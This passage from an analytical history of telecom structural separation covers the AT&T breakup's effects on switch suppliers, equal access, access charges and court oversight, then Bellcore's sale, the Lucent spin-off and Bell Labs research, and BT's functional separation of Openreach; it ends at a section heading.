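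AT&T lost its hold on the market for new telephone switches within about six years of the breakup. According to Sirbu, Greenwald and colleagues in *Advances in Network Technology*, AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had been close to being the only supplier before then. By the end of the 1980s, the Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom had taken about half of the regional companies' purchases of digital switches, and the two manufacturers together had more than 90%. The timing helped Northern Telecom, because almost none of the regional companies' lines ran through digital switches at the start of 1984. By 1989, more than 36% did. Sirbu thought that if the breakup had come seven or eight years later, the local companies would already have committed to Western Electric's switches.

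These figures cover new switches, and the older ones still needed parts. Regional companies that bought from a second manufacturer also still depended on their suppliers. Manufacturers sold the switch cheaply and earned most of their profit later from extra circuit boards, maintenance and new software. A regional company that wanted to offer a new calling feature had to ask the manufacturer to write the software. Because training staff on two designs was expensive, most regions favoured one supplier. NYNEX bought mainly from Northern Telecom, while Bell Atlantic seemed to prefer AT&T.

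The usual solution would have been to start making switches, but the decree prohibited that. In 1985 Ameritech began work on an alternative, in which the telephone company would run new features on separate computers that it programmed itself. The first components of this "Intelligent Network" were not scheduled to be available until 1993.

AT&T needed the regional companies as customers. Greene estimated in 1987 that they bought about 70% of the telecommunications equipment produced in the country. This dependence became awkward as the regional companies prepared to compete with AT&T in long-distance service. Mark Rosenblum, AT&T's vice-president for law and public policy, said in *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* (1995) that the rivalry was damaging AT&T's equipment sales. He gave this as one reason for the company's decision to spin off its equipment business, which became Lucent.

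### Access to the local lines

After the breakup, AT&T's long-distance calls still began and ended on the wires of the local companies it had given up, just as MCI's did. AT&T depended on those companies but no longer had any say in how they ran their networks.

The decree required the regional companies to provide equal access, which meant giving every long-distance company connections of the same type, quality and price as those they gave AT&T, their former owner. Callers would no longer have to dial extra digits to use MCI. Each local company had to begin offering equal access by 1 September 1984, extend it to a third of its lines by 1 September 1985 and cover all of them a year later. A company could obtain an exception for old electromechanical switches or for exchanges with fewer than 10,000 lines, but only if it proved that the cost outweighed the benefit to users. Local companies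 had to charge a rival less wherever its connection was still worse than AT&T's.

Much of the old equipment could not provide equal access. The regional companies could add devices to their existing exchanges or route calls through special switches, but in many cases they found it cheaper to buy digital exchanges sooner than planned. Equal access therefore depended on the manufacturers, including AT&T. This was part of the reason for the decree's priority-supply rule, which obliged AT&T to help build the connections its competitors would use. Gilroy put the expected cost of new equipment at about $2.5 billion. The regional companies were to recover this from long-distance companies, and AT&T had to guarantee whatever remained unpaid at the start of 1994, though it had some protection if local companies or regulators deliberately left it the bill.

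Customers also had to choose a long-distance company, and many would not. In December 1983 Greene allowed local companies to send those customers' calls to AT&T. Most local companies seemed likely to do so, which would have given AT&T a large advantage simply because customers had not made a choice. Pacific Telesis, however, announced that it would require customers to choose, and Northwestern Bell was expected to divide customers who had not chosen among the competing companies by quota.

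A year after the 1986 deadline passed, Greene had several motions before him accusing regional companies of violating their equal-access duties. He was still resolving questions about those duties in *U.S. v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1990), more than six years after the split.

### Who paid for the connections

Before the breakup, AT&T used long-distance revenue to keep local bills low. Experts disputed the size of the subsidy, but a newspaper report at the time gave an estimate of $10.7 billion a year, almost a fifth of the $56.5 billion in revenue the smaller AT&T expected in 1984. Once the local companies had different owners, the subsidy could no longer move between divisions of one firm.

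The FCC replaced the earlier payment system with access charges. Long-distance companies paid the local companies to use their wires and switches, and telephone customers paid a separate monthly fee. The charges made up a large part of the cost of providing long-distance service. Peter Huber, the government's consultant, estimated that access supplied by the regional companies accounted for 40 to 50% of what large businesses with private networks paid.

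This made the local companies dependent on their largest customers. If access charges were too high, a big business could set up a microwave antenna or a private cable to connect directly to a long-distance company, which was called bypass. The local companies would then have to recover more of their fixed costs from households. The local companies used this argument to support the monthly fee, which the FCC had planned to start at $2 for households in April 1984 and raise to $6 by 1988. Members of Congress objected that poorer customers might lose their telephones, and the FCC postponed the household fee until 1985.

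### Buildings, bills and customer records

AT&T and its local companies had shared buildings and machines for decades. The decree banned joint ownership of facilities but let the companies keep sharing those that handled both local and long-distance calls, through leases or other arrangements, as long as the local company controlled the local functions. Each shared asset went to the company that used it most, so one company could own a building that still housed the other's equipment.

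Billing was harder to divide, because the local companies already sent a bill to every household. They could keep billing for AT&T's calls, but to avoid favouring AT&T, they had to state on the bill that the long-distance service was separate from their local service and that other companies offered it too. They could not cut off a customer's telephone over an unpaid AT&T bill unless they offered billing to every long-distance company. They also could not take orders for long-distance service on behalf of AT&T alone.

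Customers who rented their telephones might have noticed little change after the breakup. On 1 January 1984, AT&T became the owner of millions of telephones that people had been renting from their local companies. A customer in Washington who took no action now owed the monthly rental to AT&T, but the charge still appeared on the bill from the Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company, part of Bell Atlantic.

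AT&T kept one shared system entirely, the signalling network, which was a separate set of data links that the exchanges used to set up calls. The regional companies had to build their own. That removed a dependence on AT&T, but Sirbu found that it also delayed new digital services. For work that made sense only on a national scale, such as technical standards, the seven companies jointly owned Bellcore. For one year, the plan also let employees who moved between the companies keep their pension credit.

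### The bans on new businesses

The regional companies had inherited the local monopoly, so any that opened its own long-distance business would have had the same reason to mistreat MCI as AT&T once did. The decree therefore banned them from long-distance service between calling areas, from manufacturing, and from information services, such as databases that customers could reach by telephone. A regional company could have a ban lifted by showing "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter.

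A Bell company could also ask for a waiver, an exception for a particular case. Greene allowed some companies to offer mobile service across the boundary between two calling areas, for example, because drivers in large cities often crossed such boundaries. Requests went through the Justice Department before they reached him, and a backlog grew. In the mid-1980s, eight delayed requests had been pending for an average of five months, long enough that the court ordered the department to act. Critics in Congress later complained that the average wait had reached two and a half years.

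The most important test of the bans came in 1987, with the Justice Department's first report on whether they were still necessary. The department had promised to report on this regularly, and it hired Huber, an engineer and lawyer, to study the industry for the first report. Huber expected new technology to spread switching across many smaller machines and eventually weaken the local monopoly, but he found that the monopoly was still strong. About 99.9% of the traffic between calling areas travelled at least partly over the lines of the regional companies or of independent local companies. The Justice Department found only 24 customers in the country who bypassed them. NTIA (1987), a study from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, likewise found that the regional companies did not yet face much competition for many of their services.

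The Justice Department nevertheless recommended lifting the bans on manufacturing and information services. It also proposed letting each regional company offer long-distance service outside its own region, but withdrew that idea after reading the objections. About 170 organisations and individuals joined the dispute, and Greene received some 6,000 pages of briefs.

Greene kept the bans that barred the regional companies from long-distance service and manufacturing. The companies argued that seven of them were less dangerous than one Bell System, since none was big enough to dominate the national equipment market. Greene replied that each still controlled the lines in its own region. According to Huber, a regional company that bought only from its own factory would close 5 to 15% of the national market to other manufacturers, depending on the product. If all seven did so, about 70% would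 be closed.

The companies also pointed to their progress on equal access. Greene answered that they could "chip away" at it as technology changed, especially if they had a long-distance business to favour. He also thought that the prospect of waivers would encourage them to resist equal access in the meantime. This second point is persuasive, because a company that expects to compete in long-distance service soon already has some reason to disadvantage its future rivals.

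Greene relaxed some of the rules, giving the regional companies more freedom to store and transmit other people's information and to enter businesses unrelated to telecommunications. He lifted the rest of the information services ban in 1991, after an appeals court told him to reconsider.

### Prices and competition after the split

AT&T's share of interstate long-distance minutes fell from 80% at the end of 1984 to 71.2% in the third quarter of 1987 and 66.8% in early 1989. Sirbu credited much of the decline to equal access and to the ballots in which customers chose a long-distance company. By 1987 the country had about 530 long-distance companies, but only eight served 25 or more states. In October 1995 the FCC ruled that AT&T no longer had the power to control prices in the domestic long-distance market.

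The evidence on prices is less clear. Rosenblum reported that long-distance prices, adjusted for inflation, fell 66% in the decade after the split. But he was defending a decree that kept the regional companies out of AT&T's main business, so he had reason to credit the decree for the drop. Regulation also lowered prices, alongside competition. The Congressional Research Service (1987) reproduced a news report that the FCC had ordered AT&T to make further cuts, bringing its planned reduction for New Year's Day 1987 to 11%.

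Customers also paid for some of the saving through their monthly bills, because part of the cost of the local network shifted from long-distance prices to those bills as the old subsidy ended. AT&T linked the two in 1983, when it warned that it would cancel a planned 10.5% price cut if Congress blocked the FCC's new fees. People who made many long-distance calls gained the most, while households that made almost none could end up paying more.

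Switch prices fell from between $400 and $500 per line to between $100 and $200, which Sirbu attributed partly to competition between AT&T and Northern Telecom. Bruce Greenwald doubted this because prices for comparable computer equipment had fallen even faster, and independent telephone companies, which the breakup had not touched, had installed digital switches at least as quickly as the regional companies. His comparison is a strong reason not to credit the breakup with the whole decline, but it does not explain how Northern Telecom won half of a market that had belonged almost entirely to Western Electric. The obvious cause of that shift is the end of common ownership.

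From 1968 onwards, FCC rulings let customers connect their own equipment. These rulings were mostly responsible for the variety of telephones and office systems that appeared in the 1980s, although the breakup often gets the credit. More broadly, Robinson, Verveer and colleagues traced the industry's transformation to economic, political and legal changes that began long before the decree.

The new competition also brought in foreign suppliers. Senator John Danforth complained to the Senate Finance Committee in 1984 that the people responsible for the breakup had hardly considered its effect on American trade.

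### Regulation by a court

The government had chosen a breakup because it distrusted conduct rules, but the decree included many of them, and Greene spent twelve years applying them. In 1988, for example, he ruled on telephone credit cards and pay phones. Critics said that a single judge had become the regulator of a national industry, without the FCC's staff or Congress's political accountability. The FCC itself supported the regional companies' request to enter the long-distance market.

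Greene shared some of this concern and said he wanted to reduce his role, but he argued that the proposals for loosening the bans would have increased it. If a regional company could sell long-distance service only outside its own region, someone would have to work out which equipment, marketing and staff served which calls. If waivers depended on whether a state had opened its local market, the court would have to study state and local regulation across the country, possibly county by county.

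Rosenblum went further and called the decree "one of the most successful remedies in antitrust history". He and Greene were hardly neutral, but the history of the FCC's orders to AT&T supports their view that fair treatment had been difficult to enforce while one company owned both businesses. The critics were right that the breakup still had to be enforced. Much of the court's work came from the duty to connect rivals equally and the exceptions to the bans, neither of which a change of owners could replace.

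In July 1994 four of the regional companies asked Greene to end the decree. Before he acted, Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which became law on 8 February 1996. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (1996) ended the decree as of that date. Under the new law, the FCC took over deciding when each regional company could offer long-distance service to its own local customers. A company first had to satisfy the FCC that its local network was open to competitors.

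The regional companies soon began to merge. SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon after merging with GTE, another large telephone company, in 2000. SBC then bought AT&T itself in 2005, took its name, and added BellSouth the following year. Today's AT&T is thus one of the seven regional companies, and it again owns both local lines and a long-distance network. Verizon owns much of the old system in the Northeast, and U S West's business passed to a company now called Lumen. In 2026 AT&T bought Lumen's consumer fibre network, which covers many areas that U S West once served, according to the encyclopedia entry *Breakup of the Bell System*.

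## How Bell Labs was divided: Bellcore and Lucent

Before 1984 the local telephone companies helped pay for Bell Laboratories, the Bell System's research arm, out of their revenue. AT&T kept the laboratory after the breakup, so the seven regional companies set up their own organisation, Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. Its work included evaluating other companies' equipment for its owners. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, and most of Bell Labs went with it. AT&T remained one of Lucent's major customers.

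### Bellcore's staff and budget

The 1982 consent decree allowed the regional companies to share the cost of a central organisation for engineering and other services, and required them to provide a single point of contact for national emergencies. Bellcore did both jobs. According to Gilroy, it had a budget of $878 million for 1984 and expected to employ about 8,000 people by the end of that year. Each regional company owned one-seventh of it. Equal shares were reasonable at the time because the companies were similar in size, with expected 1984 revenues ranging from $7.1 billion at U S West to $9.8 billion at NYNEX.

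Physics Today reported in May 1984 that Bellcore's applied research department had a budget of $72 million, about 8% of Bellcore's total. The department started with about 350 people from Bell Labs and planned to have 480 by the end of 1985. Its staff studied network design, optical fibre and radio links, mathematics and computing, and the physics of electronic materials.

The regional companies funded about 70% of Bellcore's work project by project, but they split the cost of research equally, at a little over $10 million each. A research council, with one vice-president from each company, voted on the size of every research programme. A company that wanted a special research project needed a majority to agree. Splitting the cost gave researchers steadier funding than project-by-project payment would have, but it relied on the seven companies continuing to want much the same things.

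### What Bellcore needed from AT&T

Bellcore recruited its first researchers from Bell Labs. Alan Chynoweth, who ran Bellcore's research department, said about half of the people he approached agreed to come. Some volunteered, and promotions helped persuade others. He described the split as a negotiation in which both laboratories had the same right to the staff.

In 1984 Bellcore's new employees still shared buildings with Bell Labs at Murray Hill, New Jersey, where space was short. Bellcore planned to move many of them to Morristown.

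Patents caused a more awkward problem for some Bellcore scientists who had unfinished projects with colleagues still at AT&T. In one case, Bellcore wanted to publish the results at once but had to wait because AT&T wanted to apply for patents first. The decree guaranteed the regional companies free use of AT&T's patents, but this did not help with work that AT&T had yet to patent.

The decree required AT&T to hand over the technical information, systems and staff that the regional companies needed to run their networks. AT&T also had to support them with research until September 1987, which gave Bellcore more than three years to build up its own expertise.

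The division also left both laboratories more thinly staffed. John Rowell's solid-state laboratory at Bellcore had 100 people and covered a wider range of subjects than its counterpart at Bell Labs, which had almost 300. Some observers thought both organisations were trying to do too much with the people they had.

### How Bellcore assessed suppliers' equipment

Without Western Electric as their in-house supplier, the regional companies needed technical advice on what to buy. Bellcore wrote "generic requirements", which described the features a product should have. The regional companies used these to draw up their own specifications. Bellcore could then certify whether a product met the requirements, but each telephone company decided for itself whether to buy it.

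One requirements document from Telcordia Technologies, as Bellcore was later renamed, set out how suppliers should collect data on the quality and reliability of their products and report it on standard forms. The telephone company could then estimate what a product would cost to operate and maintain as well as to buy. Other requirements covered the physical conditions that equipment had to withstand, such as those outdoors. Rowell's laboratory contributed by studying why equipment already in the network had failed.

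Bellcore only gave advice, but suppliers could not easily ignore it because its owners bought most of the telecommunications equipment produced in the country. Its requirements outlasted the regional companies' ownership of Bellcore. Weber (2001), in *Site Covers Test Standards for Telecom Equipment*, reported that the regional companies still required products to meet them, and that manufacturers had to prove compliance before anyone could use a new technology.

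The telephone companies that owned Bellcore provided its basic budget, and they also bought the kind of equipment it tested. This is the reverse of issuer-pays, in which the party being judged chooses and pays the judge. The owners had good reason to want strict tests, since a company that bought a bad switch might have to use it for decades. Households also had an interest in Bellcore's cost, because a regulated telephone company could try to recover its payments to Bellcore through their bills. In 1992 a witness for the Florida Office of the Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, examined Southern Bell's dealings with Bellcore, having already looked at similar dealings in other states.

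Suppliers were in a weaker position. They had to give confidential information to an organisation owned by their largest customers. If its requirements happened to suit a rival's design, they could lose most of the American market. Their objections would still have needed careful weighing, because a supplier gains when its own product becomes the standard. The Lightwave column *Do we need a new Bellcore?* makes this point and adds that seeking this advantage is especially tempting for a supplier whose competitors cannot match its product's performance.

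Until 1996, the decree's ban on manufacturing protected suppliers from the worst conflict of interest, because neither Bellcore nor its owners had products of their own to favour.

### The 1996 rule on certifying and making equipment

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed the manufacturing ban by allowing a regional company to make equipment once the FCC had authorised it to offer long-distance service. Bellcore might then have been certifying equipment that competed with its owners' products. Congress addressed this in section 273(d) of the Communications Act, in Title 47 of the U.S. Code.

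Part of the section bars Bellcore by name from making equipment while it is an affiliate of more than one regional company. For this purpose, Bellcore is an affiliate if the companies hold a combined voting stake of 5%, not counting holdings of less than 1%. Selling Bellcore to an outsider would therefore free it from the ban.

Other parts apply to any organisation that certifies equipment from unaffiliated manufacturers:

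- If it certifies a class of equipment, or has done so in the previous 18 months, it may make that class only through a separate affiliate. The affiliate must have its own accounts, facilities and employees, and the two may not manufacture anything together.
- It may not favour the affiliate when it sets standards or certifies products.
- It may not pass on a manufacturer's confidential information, or use it for another purpose, without the owner's written permission. This duty continues after it stops certifying.
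- Employees who certify equipment may not work with the affiliate on selling or marketing it.
- It must certify against criteria that it has published and that others can audit. Where the industry has accepted test methods, it must use them, unless the parties funding and performing the work agree otherwise.

The rule on criteria does not apply to accredited standards bodies, which have their own procedures. An unaccredited organisation that writes industry-wide standards must also announce its plans, invite interested companies to help fund and shape the work, publish a draft and respond to the companies' comments. "Industry-wide" means work funded by, or done for, local telephone companies with at least 30% of the country's lines.

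Only a company that helped fund a standard could challenge it on technical grounds, so a small manufacturer that could not afford to contribute would have to accept a standard that its larger competitors had helped write. If the parties had not agreed on how to settle disputes, they could use a default process, which had to produce an answer within 30 days. The FCC adopted rules for this process in 1996 (Federal Register, 1996).

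Most of these duties are temporary. The FCC must lift the separate-affiliate, standard-setting and criteria rules for a class of equipment once customers have a commercially viable alternative to the certifier. Congress evidently expected competition between certifiers to replace some of the regulation. But the duty to protect confidential information does not expire this way.

Section 273(d) requires functional separation rather than divestiture, so the same shareholders can own both the certifier and the manufacturer, and they still gain if a rival's product fails its test. The 18-month rule does stop a company that has inspected its competitors' switches from closing its certification business and immediately using the same organisation to make switches. Auditable criteria should help expose favouritism, because an outsider can check a measurement against a published limit, but they are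 less useful where the certifier has to make a judgment. The FCC proposed further rules to encourage "fair and open forums" for setting standards and certifying equipment.

### From the regional companies to Ericsson

In April 1995 the regional companies put Bellcore up for sale after considering their options for a year. It had 6,000 employees, an annual budget of $1 billion and no profits, as Andrews reported in *Psst! Want to Buy a Research Lab?* The owners' interests had diverged, and some owners now saw one another as potential rivals.

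This rivalry undermined the case for a shared laboratory. When the companies served separate territories, all seven could use the same discovery without taking customers from one another. Once they expected to compete, shared research gave none of them an advantage over the others. Hoke's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* reported that the companies had become less willing to use Bellcore and that its scientists found it harder to do their work. It also warned that researchers might leave before a buyer was found.

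Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an engineering and technology contractor in San Diego, bought Bellcore. RCR Wireless reported a rumoured price of $700 million, which the seven owners would divide equally. The owners kept the valuable "Bell" name, so SAIC had to rename the company within a year and chose Telcordia. Bellcore had about 5,600 employees and more than 600 patents at the time of the sale, according to Lightwave's *New owner to unleash Bellcore expertise*. At least nine states had to approve the sale, which closed in 1997.

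Bellcore had been shrinking well before SAIC took over. It employed about 30% fewer people than Gilroy had expected for the end of 1984. Its budget had passed $1 billion, but consumer prices had risen by about half since its first year, so the budget probably bought less than it had then.

After the sale, Bellcore no longer depended on its seven owners for capital, but it still needed customers. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) found that the laboratory had to look for support beyond the regional companies and later radically changed its research. Some analysts had doubted from the start that it could compete in a market where telephone companies watched their costs more closely.

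SAIC later sold Telcordia to two private equity firms, and in 2012 Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telephone equipment, bought it. Telcordia, which had started out assessing suppliers for their customers, thus came to belong to a supplier. Section 273(d) did not prohibit this, but it would have required Ericsson to use a separate affiliate to manufacture any class of equipment that Telcordia still certified for other manufacturers, unless the FCC had already found adequate alternatives.

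The Lightwave columnist missed the old arrangement and wished for a "truly independent body" to evaluate requirements with users in mind. He did not expect to get one, because the industry could no longer agree on much and preferred to let the market decide. His description of Bellcore is generous, since the equipment's buyers owned it and it could hardly have been neutral between them and the suppliers. But those buyers at least had a reason to care whether the equipment worked.

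### Why AT&T spun off Lucent

AT&T announced on 20 September 1995 that it would split into three companies, one of them its equipment business. The regional companies were its best equipment customers, but they were becoming its competitors in long-distance service and suspected it of planning to enter local service. Rosenblum described a similar conflict abroad, where AT&T wanted to sell equipment to national telephone companies while competing with them in services.

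The share prospectus called the obstacles to selling equipment to AT&T's competitors "severe", according to *Advisory Opinion Request of Lucent Technologies Inc* (1996) by Sidley & Austin, Lucent's law firm. The firm was asking the Federal Election Commission to treat Lucent's and AT&T's political funds as unconnected, so it had a reason to emphasise the companies' independence.

No court had ordered the spin-off, but it was also expected to end an older antitrust problem. When AT&T bought the mobile telephone company McCaw in 1994, the Justice Department feared that AT&T would mistreat McCaw's rivals, some of which used AT&T equipment and could not quickly replace it. AT&T rejected this theory but accepted a consent decree that put barriers between its equipment business and McCaw. Rosenblum argued that separate ownership would remove even the theoretical basis for the complaint.

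Early sales suggest that AT&T had understood its customers correctly. According to RCR Wireless' *Lucent Revenues Exceed Last Year*, local telephone companies bought significantly more from Lucent in the first quarter of its 1996 financial year, and Lucent attributed the increase to the restructuring. AT&T had not yet given up its shares, so the customers apparently responded to the announcement alone, although the explanation is Lucent's own and the evidence covers only one quarter.

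### What Lucent still needed

AT&T sold 17.6% of Lucent to the public in April 1996. It distributed the other 82.4% to its own shareholders on 30 September, according to AT&T's *Form 8-K* (1996), a filing with the US securities regulator. AT&T's shareholders therefore owned more than four-fifths of Lucent on the first day of full separation. The lawyers expected the two groups of shareholders to diverge as people traded the shares.

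The companies prepared for the separation with a set of contracts. The lawyers' summary of the prospectus describes these terms:

| What Lucent needed | What AT&T agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Buy at least $3 billion a year of products, licensed materials and services | 1996 to 1998 |
| Data processing, telecommunications and office support | Provide interim services while the companies built separate systems | 1 January 1998, with a few exceptions |
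| Intellectual property | Grant Lucent the rights to use it | Some rights could end if Lucent offered services like AT&T's before 1 February 2001 |

The guaranteed minimum of $3 billion in purchases was 14% of Lucent's 1995 revenue of $21.4 billion. The lawyers called this a small percentage and expected it to fall as Lucent grew and found other customers. Still, few companies could lose a seventh of their revenue without trouble, and the three-year commitment gave Lucent time to prepare.

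The condition on intellectual property let AT&T discourage Lucent from competing with it, even though Lucent was now an independent equipment maker. Lucent said it had no plans to offer telephone services, because doing so would have put it in competition with most of its major customers. If that was true, the condition restricted Lucent very little in practice.

Lucent also lost AT&T's help in lending money to customers. Telephone companies increasingly expected equipment makers to finance new networks, sometimes with a billion dollars or more. RCR Wireless' *AT&T's Readies to Cut Systems Business* reported a warning in the prospectus that Lucent might be unable to offer acceptable terms without AT&T's support. Sprint's mobile venture had just chosen Lucent and Northern Telecom to supply a network worth more than $3 billion, and it wanted financing from both. Lucent arranged to borrow up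 to $1 billion from Chemical Bank, but this money also had to cover its own needs.

Separation was expensive for AT&T as well. AT&T said in its *Form 8-K* (1997) that it expected lower earnings, partly because it now had to buy hardware and software from Lucent "at retail". Lucent had to make a profit on these sales, which had been internal transfers before the separation.

Almost all of Lucent's senior people came from AT&T, which had also appointed Lucent's 13 directors. The seven directors who still worked for AT&T agreed to resign before the final distribution of shares. Sidley & Austin argued that the remaining personal ties would not matter, since a divestiture creates "new economic realities that quickly dominate former allegiances". The regional companies had also begun with staff from the Bell System, and they were soon competing with AT&T and opposing it in politics. This is good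 evidence that people's loyalties can change when their employers' interests conflict, but it is weaker evidence about Lucent, which was AT&T's supplier and had good reason to please a customer that spent $3 billion a year.

### The fate of long-term research

About three-quarters of Bell Labs went to Lucent. According to the National Research Council, AT&T kept about one-fourth of the research staff, who formed AT&T Labs to work on telephone, wireless and internet services. Lucent then moved most of the development departments into its business divisions and left research with Bell Labs, according to AIP's *Bell Labs Innovations*.

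The number of researchers did not fall immediately after either split. Figures that the National Research Council took from Michael Noll, a telecommunications scholar, cover the laboratories of all the former Bell companies:

| Year | Researchers |
|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1,000 |
| 1981 | 1,200 |
| 1997 | about 1,920 |
| 2001 | 1,570 |

The total grew by 60% between 1981 and 1997, a period that includes the 1984 breakup and the Lucent spin-off, then fell by 18% in four years. Spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. The National Research Council called this significant growth, but consumer prices almost doubled over the same period, so the companies' real spending barely changed. The spending figures also include product development, which usually costs far more than research. In 1998, for instance, Lucent spent 10% of its revenue on research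 and development and only 1% on pure research, according to RCR Wireless' *Lucent Says Future Is Bright, Particularly for the Company*.

These numbers do not measure how long a scientist could pursue a question before a manager asked for a product. The National Research Council concluded that the industry had moved away from long-term research, and linked the change to the loss of the old funding system. For almost six decades, Bell Labs relied largely on a levy on local telephone revenue, which state regulators had approved. The local companies had a monopoly, so customers could not avoid the charge by switching to a cheaper company. The money supported work on the transistor, the laser and information theory.

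After 1984 the regional companies' contributions went to Bellcore, and Bell Labs gradually focused more on products, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*. AT&T continued to fund research from its own telephone revenue, but MCI and Sprint were pushing down its prices. A company in that position can see that its basic research may help competitors who paid nothing for it. The National Research Council pointed out that the breakup left no single company in charge of the whole network or of the research that would shape its future.

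Some other explanations have little to do with the splits. Long-term research declined in many parts of American industry, including at companies that no government had broken up. The telecommunications market then collapsed, and Lucent's revenue fell by about 70% between its 2000 and 2003 financial years. The National Research Council thought that funding a laboratory at 1% of revenue might be the best practice for a large equipment maker, but under such a rule the laboratory's budget falls at the same rate as revenue.

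Some research also moved elsewhere. Much of the early work on the Internet took place outside the telephone companies, with money from the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. Noll's figures cover only the Bell companies, so they exclude this work. A smaller Bell Labs therefore did not necessarily mean less telecommunications research nationwide.

It is hard to blame the 1984 breakup for the later fall in staff, since the laboratories were still growing thirteen years afterwards. The breakup more plausibly changed what researchers did, because it removed the money that had allowed them to ignore the market. The link with ownership is clearer in Bellcore's case. Its owners became competitors, lost interest in paying for common research and sold the company before the market collapsed.

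Before the breakup, the Bell System adopted some of the laboratory's inventions slowly or not at all, because it had few competitors. The National Research Council credited the new industry structure with bringing innovations to market faster, and it did not want to restore the monopoly. But it warned that companies were still drawing on knowledge from earlier decades, so the full effect of doing less long-term research might not yet be visible.

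## Separation inside a group and full separation: Openreach and Chorus

BT in the United Kingdom and Telecom in New Zealand each owned a national telephone network and competed with companies that needed that network to reach their customers. The same conflict of interest had led to the AT&T breakup. Regulators in both countries first tried to control the conflict without breaking up the company. The UK has kept to that approach since 2005, with a major revision in 2017. New Zealand tried it for about three years, and in 2011 Telecom spun off its network as a separate company, Chorus.

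### BT's undertakings of 2005

In June 2005 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote that BT had "both the ability and the incentive to discriminate" against rivals that were also its wholesale customers. Ofcom was ready to refer the problem to the Competition Commission, which could have investigated for years and then issued binding orders. According to Mondaq, this threat persuaded BT to negotiate. BT offered legally binding undertakings, and Ofcom accepted them instead of an inquiry.

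BT moved its local network into a new unit called Openreach. The unit stayed inside BT but had its own chief executive, managers and staff. Its managers' bonuses depended on Openreach's results rather than BT's overall results, so they had less to gain from helping BT's retail business at a rival's expense.

The undertakings also required information barriers, which are rules and technical controls that keep one part of a company from seeing another part's confidential information. A rival that orders lines from Openreach reveals where it expects to win customers, and BT's sales staff could use that information to approach those customers first. The text published by Ofcom protects confidential information about products in which BT had significant market power and other products it had to supply on equal terms.

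The most demanding rule, "equivalence of inputs", required BT's own retail business to buy the same product as its rivals, at the same price and through the same ordering system. This went further than equal access in the United States, because it made BT rely on the process it gave its competitors. BT would also lose customers if the ordering system lost orders.

According to Converge Digest, Openreach's products included local loop unbundling, in which a rival connects a customer's line to its own equipment in BT's exchange, and wholesale line rental, in which a rival resells a line that BT still runs. BT could not convert its older products immediately. According to Ofcom, it first offered to start in 2006 and finish by 2010.

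An Equality of Access Board inside BT monitored whether the company and its new unit complied.

### What the 2005 rules left with BT

Ofcom reviewed the arrangement in 2016 and found that competition had strengthened, but that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interest. According to TelecomTV's *Making digital communications work for everyone*, BT had kept control of Openreach's decisions and network budget, and had not consulted other companies enough about investments that affected them. Ofcom also thought Openreach had invested too little, as ISPreview's *Ofcom Publishes 2025 UK Report on Openreach's Independence* (2025) noted.

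Equal-treatment rules are poorly suited to this problem. Repair records will show whether engineers repair a rival's lines later than BT's. But if BT's board decides against paying for faster lines, every retailer gets the same slow network on the same terms, so BT can make that choice for its own commercial reasons without breaking the rules.

In July 2016 Ofcom proposed making Openreach a distinct company within BT Group. It would have its own brand and write its own strategy, but "within an overall budget set by BT Group". According to TelecomTV's *Plans to make digital communications work for everyone*, Ofcom reasoned that this gave Openreach as much independence as possible without the cost and disruption of a complete split. Ofcom said it would reconsider a complete split if the new model failed.

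BT agreed in March 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company, and finished transferring staff to the new company, Openreach Limited, in October 2018. Ofcom then released BT from the 2005 undertakings, which had been legally binding. Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017) describes the new commitments as voluntary. BT still owned Openreach, so this was still functional separation.

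### Who approves Openreach's budget

Under BT's *Governance Protocol* (2018), Openreach's executives draft an annual operating plan and a medium-term plan, and send them to Openreach's board and to BT Group's chief executive and chief financial officer at the same time. Openreach's board approves the drafts, but they become final only after BT Group's board has approved a summary of each.

BT has since revised the protocol, most recently in January 2026, but its board has kept the main powers. Under BT's *Matters reserved for the Board* (2026), approved in July, the board decides on the group's budget, its medium-term plan and any capital project over £100 million. It also approves the appointment and removal of Openreach's chair, chief executive and non-executive directors.

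The 2018 protocol gave BT other ways to control Openreach's money. In exceptional circumstances, such as a shortfall in its pension fund, BT Group could change Openreach's budget during the year. It could also use Openreach's cash to meet its obligations to the pension fund or any other creditor. Openreach Limited managed the network as BT's agent.

The protocol also gave Openreach's independence some protection. Nobody could serve as chair or independent director if they had worked for BT in the previous five years or currently worked for another telephone company. BT could make exceptions if it judged that a candidate's independence was "not materially compromised", but it had to notify Ofcom.

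In practice, BT leaves most commercial decisions to Openreach. In a review of its own compliance, BT (2025) reported that Openreach approved 104 papers in the year to March 2025 and sent three items to BT for a decision. This is a good sign for Openreach's everyday independence, but the count doesn't show how important the three items were.

Openreach still depends on BT for services such as billing, finance, legal advice and personnel. BT says it uses information barriers and separate staff to protect Openreach's confidential information. The review describes three breaches, all emails that BT judged trivial. In one, a security director sent BT's executive committee a summary of an incident, including how many customers of each affected telephone company had lost service. The recipients included the heads of BT's consumer and business divisions. Nobody seems to have meant any harm, but the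 email shows how easily confidential information can get past a barrier when services are shared.

Executives also move between the two companies. BT (2026) announced in February that Openreach's chief executive, Clive Selley, would leave to run BT International. Jackson (2026) reported in November that a finance director at BT Group would become Openreach's chief financial officer and join its board. BT Group's own chief financial officer, Patricia Cobian, was to take the board seat reserved for BT's nominee. Such moves are normal within a corporate group, and there is no evidence that these executives favoured BT. But a bonus tied to Openreach's results is a weaker incentive for an executive who hopes to work for BT next.

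In its September 2025 monitoring report, Ofcom found that the commitments "continue to be working well", that the breaches were few and low-risk, and that no new formal investigation was necessary. According to a long extract in ISPreview, other companies did not question the system as a whole, but some had concerns about the rollout of fibre and Openreach's programme to leave old telephone exchanges. These complaints concern investment and planning, which are harder to check than a misdirected email. BT acknowledges that counting breaches gives a narrow view of compliance.

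### The case for keeping Openreach inside BT

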